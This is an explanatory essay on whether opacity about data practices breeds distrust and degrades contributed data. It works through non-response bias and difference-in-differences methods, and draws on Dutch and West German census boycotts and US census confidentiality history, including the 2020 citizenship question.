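# Secrecy about data practices, distrust and the quality of contributed data

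## The claim and how it can be tested

Governments, hospitals, researchers and companies depend on data that other people supply. A household fills in a census form, a patient's visit to the doctor leaves a record, a hobbyist uploads photographs, and a paid worker labels pictures for an AI developer. A collector's data practices are its decisions about how to gather the data, what to use it for, who receives it and who earns from it. Contributors are the people whose answers, records, work or behaviour end up in the dataset, whether or not they know it.

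Contributors often know little about data practices. Opacity means that the collector does not tell them about these practices, or does so late, vaguely or where few will see it. Mentioning a practice only deep in the terms of service still counts as opacity, even if it legally qualifies as disclosure.

One argument against secrecy about data practices is that people who do not know what will happen to their data grow suspicious and supply worse data. If that is right, collectors have a selfish reason to be open. The claim is hard to test, though, because secrecy usually occurs alongside other factors that could also affect trust or data quality.

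### A chain of four links

The argument holds only if four things are true in turn:

1. Contributors lack information about data practices.
2. They infer something bad from the gap.
3. They change what they contribute.
4. The data gets worse.

A researcher can read the privacy notice to find out what the collector published, but also has to ask contributors what they knew. They may have skipped the notice or learned about the practice from a newspaper.

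Missing information doesn't always make people suspicious. Some never notice that it is missing, and others assume a harmless reason. The argument depends on people distrusting the collector, meaning that they expect it to use data against their interests or wishes, or at least on their disliking ambiguity (an unknown chance of harm) more than risk (a known one). Ideally, researchers measure these attitudes before anyone acts, because people who have quit can easily come up with a reason afterwards.

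Records of what people do are better evidence of a change in behaviour than what they say they do. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020), a framework for how the public can use its data to put pressure on technology companies, cites a survey in which half the respondents were interested in stopping or changing their use of a company's technology as a protest, and 30% said they already did so. It also cites research on people who had left the dating app Grindr. Most of those who removed the app did not try to close their account or delete their data, so their profiles remained even though they thought they had left.

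Finally, testing the claim requires showing that the data got worse, which means comparing them with a source outside the dataset. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a review of what happens when people do not answer surveys, gives an example from Belgium. A health survey with a response rate of 61.4% produced an estimate of poor health 19% lower than that of the national census, which had a response rate of 96.5%.

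The effect also shrinks at each step, because only some contributors go on to the next. Suppose half of all contributors notice that the collector has told them nothing, 40% of those suspect something bad, and 20% of the suspicious act on it. Then 4% of all contributors change what they supply (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2). How much this harms the data depends on who they are and what they do.

Comparing open collectors with secretive ones does not show whether distrust links secrecy to worse data. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue for bringing survey methods to AI training data. They note that American polling firms in a scheme for disclosing their methods outperform firms outside it, but they treat willingness to disclose as a proxy for quality. That seems sensible, because a firm with careful methods has less to hide, and the comparison would come out the same even if no respondent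 had heard of the scheme.

### Opacity, use, consent and exposure

The use of the data, the lack of consent and the later exposure of what was hidden tend to accompany secrecy about data practices. Any of the three can set off a protest that seems to be about the secrecy itself.

The photo app Ever had all of them. It let people store pictures on the servers of a Californian company, Everalbum. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, dates the service from 2015 to 2020. In a complaint announced in January 2021, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised not to apply face recognition to users' content unless they chose to activate it. But the company had switched the feature on automatically, with no way to turn it off, for all mobile users outside three US states and the European Union. Everalbum had also used the uploaded photos and videos to build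 models and algorithms, which its settlement with the FTC required it to delete.

Ever had closed before the complaint, so imagine a similar app that is still running when a regulator exposes it, and a user who deletes the app that month. The company's log would show the same deletion for any of four reasons. She may object to the use itself, face recognition trained on pictures of her children, and would have objected just as much if the company had asked her first. She may not mind the technology but resent that the company didn't get her consent. She may have noticed long before that the company was vague about its plans, assumed the worst, and left because of its opacity. Or she may have trusted the company completely until the regulator's announcement, and left because of the exposure.

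Changing one condition at a time helps to distinguish opacity, lack of consent and contributors' suspicion. A photo site that announces its AI training on the front page but lets nobody refuse is open about the training but lacks consent. A site that asks every member for permission to "improve our services" obtains a kind of consent but explains almost nothing. If a site hides its training perfectly, its members suspect nothing and keep uploading as before, because opacity can change behaviour only when contributors notice that they do not know how their data is used.

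This makes scandals weaker evidence than they seem. Once a secret is out, contributors know more than before, so their anger is a reaction to what they learned. They may also wonder what else the company hides, which would be an effect of opacity, but a count of closed accounts cannot separate that suspicion from dislike of what was revealed.

### What contributors can do

Contributors who distrust a collector can respond in four ways. Exit is leaving altogether, by refusing a census, closing an account or opting out. Withholding is staying but contributing less, or leaving out some items. Vincent and colleagues give the example of an Amazon customer who keeps buying but stops writing reviews. Strategic answering is changing one's answers because of how one thinks the collector will use them. Sabotage is supplying false or damaging data on purpose.

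Vincent and colleagues use different categories. Their "data strike" covers exit, withholding and the deletion of past data, and their "data poisoning" covers deceptive contributions of every kind, from a fake detail in a profile to images altered pixel by pixel. The motive behind a false answer matters for the present question. Eckman and colleagues describe survey respondents who edit a true answer to avoid revealing something sensitive, and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) who misstate their age or other characteristics to protect their privacy. Unlike saboteurs, these people are not trying to damage the dataset.

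The responses also differ in how many people must take part to have an effect. Vincent and colleagues cite research in which poisoned examples making up less than 1% of a training set changed the performance of a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), but those attacks used sophisticated methods that most annoyed users couldn't carry out. If the company finds and deletes the bad data, the sabotage has no more effect than withholding the data would have had.

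### Why it matters who leaves

When contributors leave at random, the collector is left with a smaller version of the same dataset, which gives less precise estimates. Suppose 20% of people have some trait. Halving a random sample from 840 respondents to 420 raises the standard error of the estimate, a measure of its chance variation, from about 1.4 percentage points to 2.0, but the estimate still centres on 20%. Small losses also tend to matter little in AI training, because a model's performance usually improves less with each additional batch of data. Vincent and colleagues therefore expect small data strikes to have little effect unless the strikers target particular data or recruit especially active users.

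Selective loss is a different matter. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who do not contribute differ from those who do. Let p be a person's chance of responding and y the quantity that the survey measures. Then

bias = cov(p, y) / mean(p)

where cov(p, y), the covariance, is the mean of p × y minus the mean of p times the mean of y. It is zero when p and y are unrelated, positive when people with high values of y respond more, and negative when they respond less. The formula follows from a simple fact: each person counts in the results in proportion to their chance of responding, so the expected average among respondents is approximately mean(p × y) / mean(p). Subtracting the true average, mean(y), leaves the covariance divided by the mean response rate.

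Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have a trait that makes them wary of the collector, and that they respond at 60% while everyone else responds at 90%. That yields 120 responses from people with the trait and 720 from the rest, for a high overall response rate of 84%. The trait appears in 120 of the 840 responses, or 14.3%, although the true share is 20%. In the formula, y is 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for the others, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.84 × 0.20 = −0.048. Dividing by the response rate of 0.84 gives −0.057, which is the 5.7-point underestimate. A survey of a million people with the same response rates would also give 14.3%.

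A falling response rate is weak evidence that data quality has suffered. The National Research Council describes a comparison between a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. A compilation of 59 studies also found very little correlation between non-response and bias. Volunteering is an exception. People who volunteer also answer surveys more readily, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate how much volunteering goes on.

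Collectors can sometimes correct the bias by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. This worked for an American survey of adult education that had reached too many women, because the survey had recorded each person's sex. It fails for surveys of volunteering, because volunteers are more likely to respond than non-volunteers in the same demographic group. Distrust probably resembles volunteering in this respect. Few datasets record distrust, and contributors who give a false age to protect their privacy make the data used for weighting less accurate.

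Eckman and colleagues point out that the same bias arises in training data whenever people's willingness to label is correlated with the labels they would give. If the people who agree to label online comments are also less likely to call a comment toxic, a model trained on their labels will classify fewer comments as toxic too.

The formula accounts for the error from people who don't respond, but not the error from people who answer falsely. Even if all 1,000 people in the example respond, the survey's estimate is 15% when a quarter of those with the trait deny having it, which is nearly the same error as before.

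### Comparing changes

Comparing contributors' behaviour before and after an event is not enough to show that the event changed it, since something else may have changed in the meantime. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide for practitioners, calls it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. Its basic form needs "just four means", the average outcome in each group before and after the event.

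Suppose one photo site announces that it will train AI on its members' pictures and a similar site makes no change. The invented figures below are average monthly uploads per member.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site that announced AI training | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Site that made no change | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Uploads fell by three at the first site and by one at the unchanged site. In a difference-in-differences analysis, we assume that the first site would also have lost one upload without the announcement, so we attribute the other two to the announcement (−3 − (−1) = −2). If we looked only at the first site, we would attribute all three to the announcement. If we compared the sites only afterwards, we would find no effect, because their uploads were then level.

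The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sites would have changed by the same amount without the announcement. Nobody can observe this directly, and there is often reason to doubt it. For example, a site may start selling data because its members are already leaving. The estimate also depends on whether change is measured in amounts or percentages. The unchanged site lost 12.5% of its uploads. If the other site would have lost the same percentage without the announcement, its figure would have fallen to 8.75, and the effect would be −1.75. Baker and colleagues also require that nobody reacts before the event. If rumours had already led some members to leave, the "before" figure would include part of the effect and the estimate would be too small. The estimate would also shrink if members of the unchanged site read the news and began to worry about their own pictures.

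Even a flawless estimate here would measure the effect of the whole announcement, including the new use of the pictures, the terms and the publicity. To isolate the effect of opacity, a researcher has to keep the use of the data and the right to refuse the same and vary only what people know.

### Other explanations

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that people object to how their data is used, because they would leave and complain in the same ways if secrecy were the cause. Researchers can test for this by telling some people everything about the use and seeing whether they still refuse. If they refuse as often as people who know little, secrecy doesn't explain the refusals. They may even refuse more often, which would mean that secrecy had kept people contributing.

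Contributors may also hold back to protect their income. A photographer whose pictures train an image generator may lose commissions to it, and so has reason to upload less even if the site has been open about its data practices. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024) examines photographers whose pictures the stock-image site Unsplash released for AI research, and treats limiting access and making less new work as strategic choices. If income is the motive, professionals should react more strongly than hobbyists, and payment should bring some of them back.

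Indifference can be mistaken for either distrust or trust. Survey response rates fell for years without a scandal to explain each fall, and many people ignore a form because they would rather do something else. Some respondents falsely answer "no" to finish sooner, because they have learned that a "yes" brings follow-up questions. People who keep contributing after a revelation may not care about it, or may depend on the service too much to leave.

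Chatbots have also replaced some of the activity that used to produce data. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT has no reason to post the question on a public forum, whether or not she trusts its owners. This is a serious problem for testing the claim, because chatbots spread in the same years that AI developers' use of such forums became controversial. Another forum is a poor comparison if chatbots are worse at answering its members' questions. A better test would compare members of the same forum, with access to the same chatbots, when the owner has used some members' posts but not others'.

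## Census boycotts in the Netherlands and West Germany, 1971 to 1987

A census is useful for studying the effects of distrust because the law obliges everyone to answer and the statistical office knows roughly how many forms should come back. Protest movements urged people not to return their forms in the Netherlands in 1971 and in West Germany in 1983 and 1987.

### The Dutch census of 1971

The Dutch statistical office, CBS, publicised its census widely. According to its own history, *Census forms burned in the street*, it sent leaflets to four million households, advertised on radio and television, and made a programme in seven languages for migrant workers. Most of what alarmed people was public knowledge. Everyone had to give their name so that staff could correct the answers against the population register, the municipal record of who lives where. CBS would also process the answers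 by computer for the first time. At the same time, a government committee published plans for a central register that would give every Dutch person a number.

A Committee for Census Vigilance, founded in September 1970, organised meetings nationwide. It argued that the registers and a sample survey made a full count unnecessary, that questions about belief, disability and income were too personal, and that the name and address on the cover page made every answer traceable. It called computers "people-sorting machines". In October the journalist Martin van Amerongen reminded readers of the weekly *Vrij Nederland* how smoothly the population registry had served the persecution of the Jews during the German occupation. The director of CBS told a public meeting in Amsterdam that the unrest was the audience's own fault, and the newspapers thought his remark made things worse. In January 1971,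 25 organisations called for a boycott.

These people were objecting to things CBS had told them, or to what a later government might do with a list of names. A less conspicuous plan was to keep a 10% sample of the forms, with names and addresses, for more than ten years and link it to the 1981 census, to study how people changed jobs and households. As Vliegen, a CBS statistician, explains in *From Census To Integrated Population Data Or Socio-Demographic Accounts* (1990), this possibility appeared in the executive regulations, where few contributors would look. The responsible minister had to cancel the plan a few weeks before the census. On 12 February, just over two weeks before census day, the government also promised to delete details about vulnerable groups after six months, and not to prosecute the children of Jews and Resistance fighters if they refused.

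CBS received no answers from almost 300,000 people, or 2.3% of the population. Most of them were not at home on census day. According to CBS, just over 23,000 refused, which is 0.2% of the population and about one in thirteen of those missing. Even so, *The Dutch Virtual Census 2001* (Linder, 2004) gives the usual explanation for the missing answers, that people increasingly distrusted the government and feared losing rights or benefits because of their answers.

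The historian Larry Frohman gives a much higher figure. He writes in *Archiv für Sozialgeschichte* (2012) that 30% of the Dutch population refused to return their forms and that many others gave plainly inaccurate answers. His sources are German press reports from 1983. The CBS figure is more credible because CBS had the forms, but a count of refusals does not measure how many people gave false answers.

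The missing forms had little effect on the census results. Municipalities supplied most of the missing information from their registers, except for religion and occupation, which the registers did not record reliably. Even for these two, the possible error was small. If 2.3% of people are missing, the published share of Catholics, for example, can be off by at most 2.3 percentage points, however much the missing people differ from everyone else. Refusers alone could shift it by at most 0.2 points.

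### The abandoned census of 1981

The next Dutch census was due in 1981, but the government called it off after 26% of people did not respond to pilot surveys. Parliament decided to withdraw the Census Act in 1991, so the 1971 census was the last of its kind. Public distrust may have ended the Dutch census, but these events alone don't prove it.

The reasons people gave in the pilot do not support that explanation. CBS reports that only 7% of the non-respondents had refused because of privacy concerns or fear of misuse. By far the most common reason was a lack of interest in surveys. The privacy refusals made up about 1.8% of the people approached (7% of the 26% who did not respond), so non-response would still have been about 24% if all of them had taken part.

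Stated reasons are not entirely reliable, because someone who distrusts the government may say "not interested" to end the conversation sooner. But even if distrust accounted for three times the stated share, about a fifth of the people approached would have stayed out for other reasons. The 1.8% is well above the 0.2% who refused in 1971. Distrust may have grown since then, or people may refuse a pilot more readily than a real census.

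Distrust contributed to the end of the census mainly through its effect on officials. After the commotion of the 1970s, CBS did not look forward to another census, and it described the high non-response as "not unwelcome". Researchers resented how quickly CBS gave in. The sociologist Herman Vuijsje called the decision careless because it broke off a valuable series of data. Cost later became another argument against a conventional census. Linder estimates that one would have cost about 300 million euros in the early 2000s, compared with 3 million for a census compiled from existing sources.

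The data got worse for a while. CBS took demographic data from the population register and data on work and education from its Labour Force Survey, which covered 5% of the population in 1981 and 1% in 1991. These sources could not give as much regional detail as a census. Vliegen wrote in 1990 that CBS did not link individual records between sources, more for public and political reasons than technical ones.

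CBS compiled the 2001 Dutch census by linking tax, employment and social security records to the population register, so residents no longer had a form to refuse. It linked the records using each person's fiscal number, which it replaced with a code to protect privacy. The census therefore depended on record matching and personal numbers, both of which the protesters of 1971 had opposed.

### The West German boycott of 1983

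West Germany's parliament passed its census law in March 1982 without controversy. The census had fewer intrusive questions than the 1970 census. That September a pacifist group, War Resisters' International, made the first call for a boycott, objecting that the government demanded answers from citizens while refusing to say where it kept nuclear missiles. Few people took up the call. The movement grew out of a meeting in Hamburg about computerised personnel records, and by early March 1983 it had about 400 local groups.

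Most of the controversy concerned section 9 of the law, on who could receive the answers. Municipalities could use them to correct their population registers. Munich offered census takers a bonus for every unregistered resident they found, and twice as much for a foreigner. The law said that officials must not use this information against the person concerned, but Frohman points out that an official who learned of an offence from a census form would still have a duty to enforce the law. Ministries could receive individual records without names, and the wording did not prevent them from passing these to the police or intelligence agencies, which had enough other information to identify the people concerned.

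The layout of the form looked suspicious too. The questions began on the back of the sheet that identified the head of the household, so nobody could separate names from answers without destroying the paper, and destroying the 1970 census forms had taken ten years. Each form also had an eight-digit code for keeping track of the paperwork, but there were no explicit rules on making the data anonymous. Frohman thinks this lack of rules encouraged people to expect the worst. If he is right, contributors inferred something bad from missing information.

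The 1970 law had also allowed municipalities to correct their registers with census data, and it had not provoked a comparable boycott, so this use alone does not explain the protests. The comparison does not show that uncertainty caused them either, because computers had made the same clause more powerful. A list that clerks once had to check by hand could now be combined with other records in seconds.

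A survey for the Interior Ministry in autumn 1983 found that 45% of the population did not agree that everyone should fill in the form. Half of those questioned opposed the census because they feared misuse of their information, including 92% of Green supporters and even 40% of supporters of the governing Christian Democrats. But the survey followed months of publicity, and no one could compare these opinions with what people did, because the Federal Constitutional Court had stopped the census that April, two weeks before it was due to begin. The eight judges unanimously suspended the disputed parts of section 9 and voted five to three to suspend the rest of the census.

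### The right to informational self-determination

The Federal Constitutional Court's final ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), established a right to "informational self-determination", under which individuals decide, in principle, who may learn and use their personal data.

The court reasoned that computers can store personal data indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with data from elsewhere into a profile that the person cannot check. People who cannot tell who knows what about them are less free to plan and decide how to act. If they worry that someone may record unusual behaviour and keep the record, they will avoid such behaviour. The court gave the example of people who may stay away from a political assembly or a citizens' initiative because they expect the authorities to record who takes part. Since a democracy depends on its citizens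 taking part, the court concluded that this harms everyone, including those who do not stay away.

Uncertainty is enough for this to happen, even if nobody misuses or collects the data. The court also concluded that no data is insignificant under automatic processing, because a harmless fact may become revealing when combined with others. The sensitivity of an answer therefore depends on how the state can use and link it, as well as on how intimate the question is.

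Besides its argument about political freedom, the court made one about data quality. It reasoned that official statistics need truthful answers, which people may not give unless they can trust the state to protect their data. Without transparency and strict protection, it predicted, distrust would eventually make people less willing to cooperate. This is very close to the claim that secrecy leads to worse data, but the prediction could not be checked against the suspended census, which had produced no answers. The court did find one failure of openness: the authorities had not recognised early enough that people needed reliable information about the census, and misconceptions about its scope and purposes might have caused some of the alarm.

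The state may restrict the right only for an overriding public interest, under a clear law, and no further than necessary. Applying this standard, the court upheld the census itself but struck down most of the rules on passing on the data.

| Part of the 1983 law | What it provided for | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 2 to 5 | Compulsory questions about people, homes and workplaces | Upheld, apart from one item not at issue, on condition of further safeguards |
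| Section 9(1) | Municipalities correct their population registers with census data | Void |
| Section 9(2) | Ministries and bodies they designate receive individual records without names | Void |
| Section 9(3) | Municipalities receive individual records without names for local planning | Void |
| Section 9(4) | Researchers in public service receive individual records without names or addresses | Upheld |

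The provisions the court struck down either combined statistical and administrative uses of the data or left the purpose unclear. A citizen reading section 9(2) could not tell whether an authority would use her answers to compile statistics or to make administrative decisions. The court allowed data sharing for research because researchers are generally not interested in particular individuals.

It also demanded more protection during the count. The authorities had to inform people of their rights in writing and tell them which answers were voluntary. They had to keep names and addresses apart from the other data and delete them as soon as possible. Census takers could not work near their homes or where their jobs created a conflict of interest.

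### The revised census of 1987

Parliament approved a new law in September 1985, and the census took place in May 1987. Municipalities had to shield their census offices from the rest of the administration. People could post the form instead of handing it to the census taker, and whoever answered the door could give the names of other household members to the census office alone. The federal statistical office (Statistisches Bundesamt) published a brochure on data protection, *Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, with the claim in its subtitle that statistics depend on the trust of respondents. Such assurances can fail to reassure people. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*, a German study of confidentiality promises in surveys, reports three experiments in which respondents assumed there must be a particular reason for mentioning confidentiality.

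Some West Germans remained unconvinced by the new law. The Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time* (1987) reported that about 40% of people had not cooperated fully in a trial census in Stuttgart the year before. Some of them may have skipped only a question or two, so this figure is not a refusal rate. Cities also struggled to find census takers. Two months before the count, West Berlin had 5,000 of the 20,000 it needed and Hamburg had 3,000 of 13,000.

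By the end of April there were about 1,000 boycott groups, and the Greens, who had seats in parliament, were the most prominent. The activists disagreed about tactics. Some wanted people to hand their forms to the movement, which could then prove how many had refused. Others preferred sabotage in the strict sense, which became known as the *Schummellinie*, or "fudging line". They would delay, evade and give false answers that might slip past the plausibility checks, until the results were unusable. The Green politician Petra Kelly sent the census office in Bonn 125 detailed questions and asked for answers so that she could decide about the form.

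Police responded by confiscating leaflets, tapping phones and carrying out at least 150 raids in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate alone. Some opponents resorted to violence, and a bomb went off at the registry office in Leverkusen.

The safeguards also caused problems. Statistisches Bundesamt's *Volkszählung 1987* (1992), the statistical office's review of the census, describes an unexpectedly large number of posted forms, many of which needed follow-up. The option of keeping names from the census taker may have made it harder to count households and dwellings exactly in large cities. Because of special rules for prisons, psychiatric hospitals and other institutions, the census missed some of their residents. Some small municipalities exchanged census takers to keep them away from their own neighbourhoods, and residents were often wary of the strangers. Poor data in 1987 therefore does not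 always indicate distrust, though people may have posted their forms because they did not trust the census taker.

### Hostile opinions and completed forms

Gräf, Kühnel and Scheuch (1987), researchers at the University of Cologne, tracked public opinion throughout the census with five separate surveys and a panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly. The journal of the civil-liberties organisation Humanistische Union reviewed an unpublished July 1987 interim report on the results. The review, *Volkszählung und die Probleme der Begleitforschung* (1988), breaks down attitudes by party. Hostility to the census was 22% among Christian Democrat voters, 49% among Social Democrats and 84% among Greens. Weighting each party by its number of respondents gives about 40% overall.

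Many of these people took part anyway. The researchers found that a critical attitude did not necessarily lead to a boycott. The reviewers complained that the researchers had not investigated why so many critics gave in. The reviewers' account of critics giving in is more believable because they opposed the census and had no reason to play down the boycott. One possible reason appears in the interim report, which found that the threat of penalties made people more willing to take part.

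The number of refusals depends on when they are counted. Boycott organisers themselves estimated that only about 2% had refused in the countryside. In Wiesbaden, 15% of the forms were still missing in mid-September despite several reminders, but another 10% of residents had not received a form. At least 45,000 households in Cologne had not returned theirs by 20 October. Hamburg still lacked about 150,000 personal forms at the end of the year, according to Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung 1987 der Daten-GAU*. The missing forms include those of people who were away, slow or overlooked.

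By spring 1988 most cities reported a boycott rate below 1%. This is the best estimate of how many people refused to the end, but it excludes those who refused at first and later complied. Officials could fill the remaining gaps from the population registers, which allowed the interior minister to claim that nearly 100% of the population had taken part.

Opponents were disproportionately young, educated and left-wing, so the refusals probably caused some non-response bias. But with 1% missing, the error in any national percentage is at most one percentage point. The error could be larger in a student district, where refusers lived close together.

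There is no comparable estimate for false answers. In Wiesbaden half of the posted forms had defects, but a defect can be an honest mistake or an empty box, and a skilful lie would have passed the checks undetected. Some people were encouraged to lie. In November 1987 Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief an alle diejenigen, die sich nicht ohne weiteres volkszählen ließen*, an open letter to boycotters, recommended the "pious fraud" of the good soldier Schweik, a fictional soldier who gets the better of his superiors by seeming to obey.

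The population count did not collapse. In West Berlin, a centre of the boycott, census takers found at least 130,000 more people than the city had on its registers. The newspaper *Die Zeit* took this as proof that the census had been worthwhile. The count does not show whether those people told the truth about their jobs or education.

### Safeguards, fines and habit

The court's ruling probably weakened the boycott. Liberals and conservatives had gone to court in 1983, but Frohman writes that the 1987 movement never gained the support of the moderate middle classes. The new law had dealt with many of their legal objections, and in October 1987 the Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints against it. But in the Stuttgart trial, which also took place after the new law, about 40% of people did not cooperate fully. Frohman reports that officials widely and deliberately ignored the precautions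 that the court had demanded, so if the safeguards reassured people, the reassurance often came from promises that officials did not keep.

The evidence that fines had an effect is more direct. In August 1987 the city of Freiburg sent formal orders to 11,630 people who had not returned their forms, about 18% of those obliged to answer. A month later 6,000 forms were still missing, and by mid-November the number was down to 2,800. Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung und innere Sicherheit* attributes the fall to threats of fines, along with searches and prosecutions. It puts the November figure below 3%, although 2,800 is about 4% of those obliged to answer, going by the August figures. Some of the latecomers would have sent in their forms without a threat, so the fall overstates the effect of coercion. Still, the fall fits the Cologne finding that penalties made people more willing to take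 part, and Frohman's observation that fines were wearing down the boycott movement by early autumn.

Habit may explain more than either. Most people returned the form before anyone threatened them personally, as nearly all Dutch people had done in 1971. The interim report also found that people's immediate surroundings influenced their view of the census more than public opinion did. During the campaign, the share who believed most of the population supported the census rose from 46.6% to 57.5%. People who disliked the census but saw their neighbours filling in the forms had little reason to risk a fine.

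Separating these influences would require comparing places that had the same safeguards but different penalties. West Germany came close to this because its data protection law was national, but the states had their own rules for enforcing the duty to answer. The Statistisches Bundesamt complained that these differences made the results harder to compare. A researcher with weekly return figures for each state could have used them to estimate how the fines affected returns.

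## The United States census, confidentiality and the citizenship question

The United States counts its population every ten years and uses the results to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Dutch and West German protesters feared what a future government might do with census records. The US government had already used the 1940 census against Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

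### The 1940 census in wartime

A 1929 law allowed only sworn census employees to see individual forms and barred anyone from using the answers to harm the people who gave them. *Discussion* (2006), by the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, describes how the government came to suspend these protections. In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed giving the FBI access to the forms. The director of the Census Bureau opposed the plan, and the government dropped it early in 1940, partly because officials expected it to lower response to that year's census. The next director, J.C. Capt, began working to allow access within days of his appointment in 1941. He succeeded with the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which suspended the confidentiality of census records until 1947.

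The change was public. In February 1942 the New York Times reported that officials wanted information about Japanese residents and that Congress was about to withdraw the 1940 promise of confidentiality. But people had answered the census two years earlier, so they could no longer withhold their answers.

The Bureau gave the army block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army force them from their homes on the West Coast into camps. The Bureau's director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for this in 2000, after Anderson and Seltzer had drawn attention to it. The Bureau still maintained that it had never released names.

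In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer showed that the Census Bureau had disclosed the names of individual Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In the Commerce Department's files they found the Treasury Secretary's August 1943 request for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that the Bureau complied within seven days, which made Seltzer suspect that such disclosures were routine. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' data* (2007). The Secret Service wanted it for an investigation into threats against President Roosevelt, although the man who had reportedly talked of killing him was already in a psychiatric hospital.

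A Bureau spokeswoman replied that the disclosure had been legal and that privacy protections were now far stronger. Kincannon (2009), who had directed the Bureau from 2002 to 2008, resented the suggestion that officials might have hidden the evidence. He pointed out in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer* that the Bureau's archives contained lists from December 1942 that recorded disclosures of individual data. These lists weaken the charge of a cover-up, but they also contradict the Bureau's denials.

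The release of names stayed secret for 64 years, but Japanese Americans had long suspected it. To find out whether this suspicion kept them from responding to later censuses, a researcher would need to know how many Japanese Americans those censuses missed.

### How to estimate an undercount

An undercount is the share of a population that a census misses, net of people whom it counts twice or wrongly. To estimate it, the Bureau surveys a sample of blocks again, independently of the census, and matches the two sets of records person by person. Let n1 be the number of people whom the census counted correctly in those blocks, n2 the number whom the second survey found, and m the number who appear in both. The estimated population is

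N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the census counted 900 people, a second survey found 800, and 750 of those 800 were also in the census. The census therefore reached 93.75% (750/800) of the people in the second survey. If it reached the same share of the whole population, the population is 960 (900/0.9375), and the census missed 60 people, or 6.25%. If it also counted 20 people twice, its published total would be 920 and the net undercount would be only 4.2% (40/960).

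The calculation assumes that people who miss the census are no more likely than others to miss the second survey. Distrust undermines this assumption, so the method is most likely to overlook the people who are most afraid of the government. Suppose another 40 people live in the same blocks and hide from both the census and the second survey. The true population is then 1,000, but n1, n2 and m are unchanged, so the estimate is still 960.

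This is dual-system estimation, one of the two methods that the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reviews. The other, demographic analysis, estimates the population mainly from records of births, deaths and migration. It does not depend on people's willingness to answer the census, but migration is hard to estimate, and the records allow few comparisons between ethnic groups.

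The 2020 census count was close to the actual national population. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality's *Census Accuracy Five Key Results and Trends Explained* (2024) gives a net undercount of 0.24%, or 780,000 people, from the second survey and 0.35% from demographic analysis. The figure for 1940 was 5.2%, and that census took place before any wartime disclosure, so a large undercount can occur without such a disclosure.

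The national figure hides errors in opposite directions. The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) published these estimates from the second survey, with a minus sign for an undercount:

| Group | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −4.88% | −5.64% |
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% |
| Some other race | −1.63% | −4.34% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% |
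| Asian | 0.00% | +2.62% |

The Hispanic undercount more than tripled in ten years. In between, the government had tried to add a question about citizenship.

### The stated reason and the suspected one

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross, who oversaw the Census Bureau, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether each person was a US citizen. The Bureau already asked this in the American Community Survey (ACS), a much longer questionnaire sent to a sample of households every year, but the census had not asked everyone since 1950. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. PRB's *Citizenship Question Risks a 2020 Census Undercount in Every State* reports that the Bureau's chief scientist had warned him that January that the question would be "very costly" and would harm the quality of the count.

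On 27 June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, that the government may ask about citizenship in a census but that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation for adding the question appeared to be "contrived". Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Court did not say what his real reason was. Opponents pointed to the files of Thomas Hofeller, a Republican strategist who had written in 2015 that drawing electoral districts by the number of citizens would benefit Republicans and non-Hispanic White voters. The government denied that Hofeller had influenced the decision, and it withdrew the question on 2 July.

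Many immigrants feared that their answers would reach immigration enforcement. The law forbids the Bureau to release information about individuals, but articles such as one by the History News Network reminded readers of what had happened after 1940. In a 2018 Bureau survey, 24% of people were very or extremely concerned that the Bureau would share their answers with other agencies, compared with 32.5% of those born abroad. Some participants in the Bureau's focus groups thought the purpose of the citizenship question was to find undocumented immigrants.

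Contributors had therefore received an explanation, but they did not believe it and inferred a worse one. They may have been wrong about the real purpose, but the Court also found the official explanation not credible.

### Response with and without the question

The U.S. Census Bureau's *2019 Census Test Report* describes a randomised experiment in which the Bureau sent census forms to 480,000 addresses, half of them with the citizenship question. The response rate was 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Response fell by more in neighbourhoods where over 49.1% of residents were Hispanic or over 4.9% were noncitizens. The Bureau concluded that it would not have needed to hire more census takers to visit households that did not respond if the census had included the question.

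But a neighbourhood with many noncitizens also contains many citizens, so Brown and Heggeness (2024), in *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, matched the same addresses to tax, Social Security and other government records, which showed who lived there whether or not they had answered. Both economists worked with the Bureau. The households most sensitive to the question were those in which someone had an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the tax authority issues to people who owe tax but cannot get a Social Security number. Many ITIN holders have no legal right to live in the country.

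| Household | Response without the question | Response with the question |
|---|---|---|
| All addresses | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| All members US-born non-Hispanic White | 70.4% | 69.7% |
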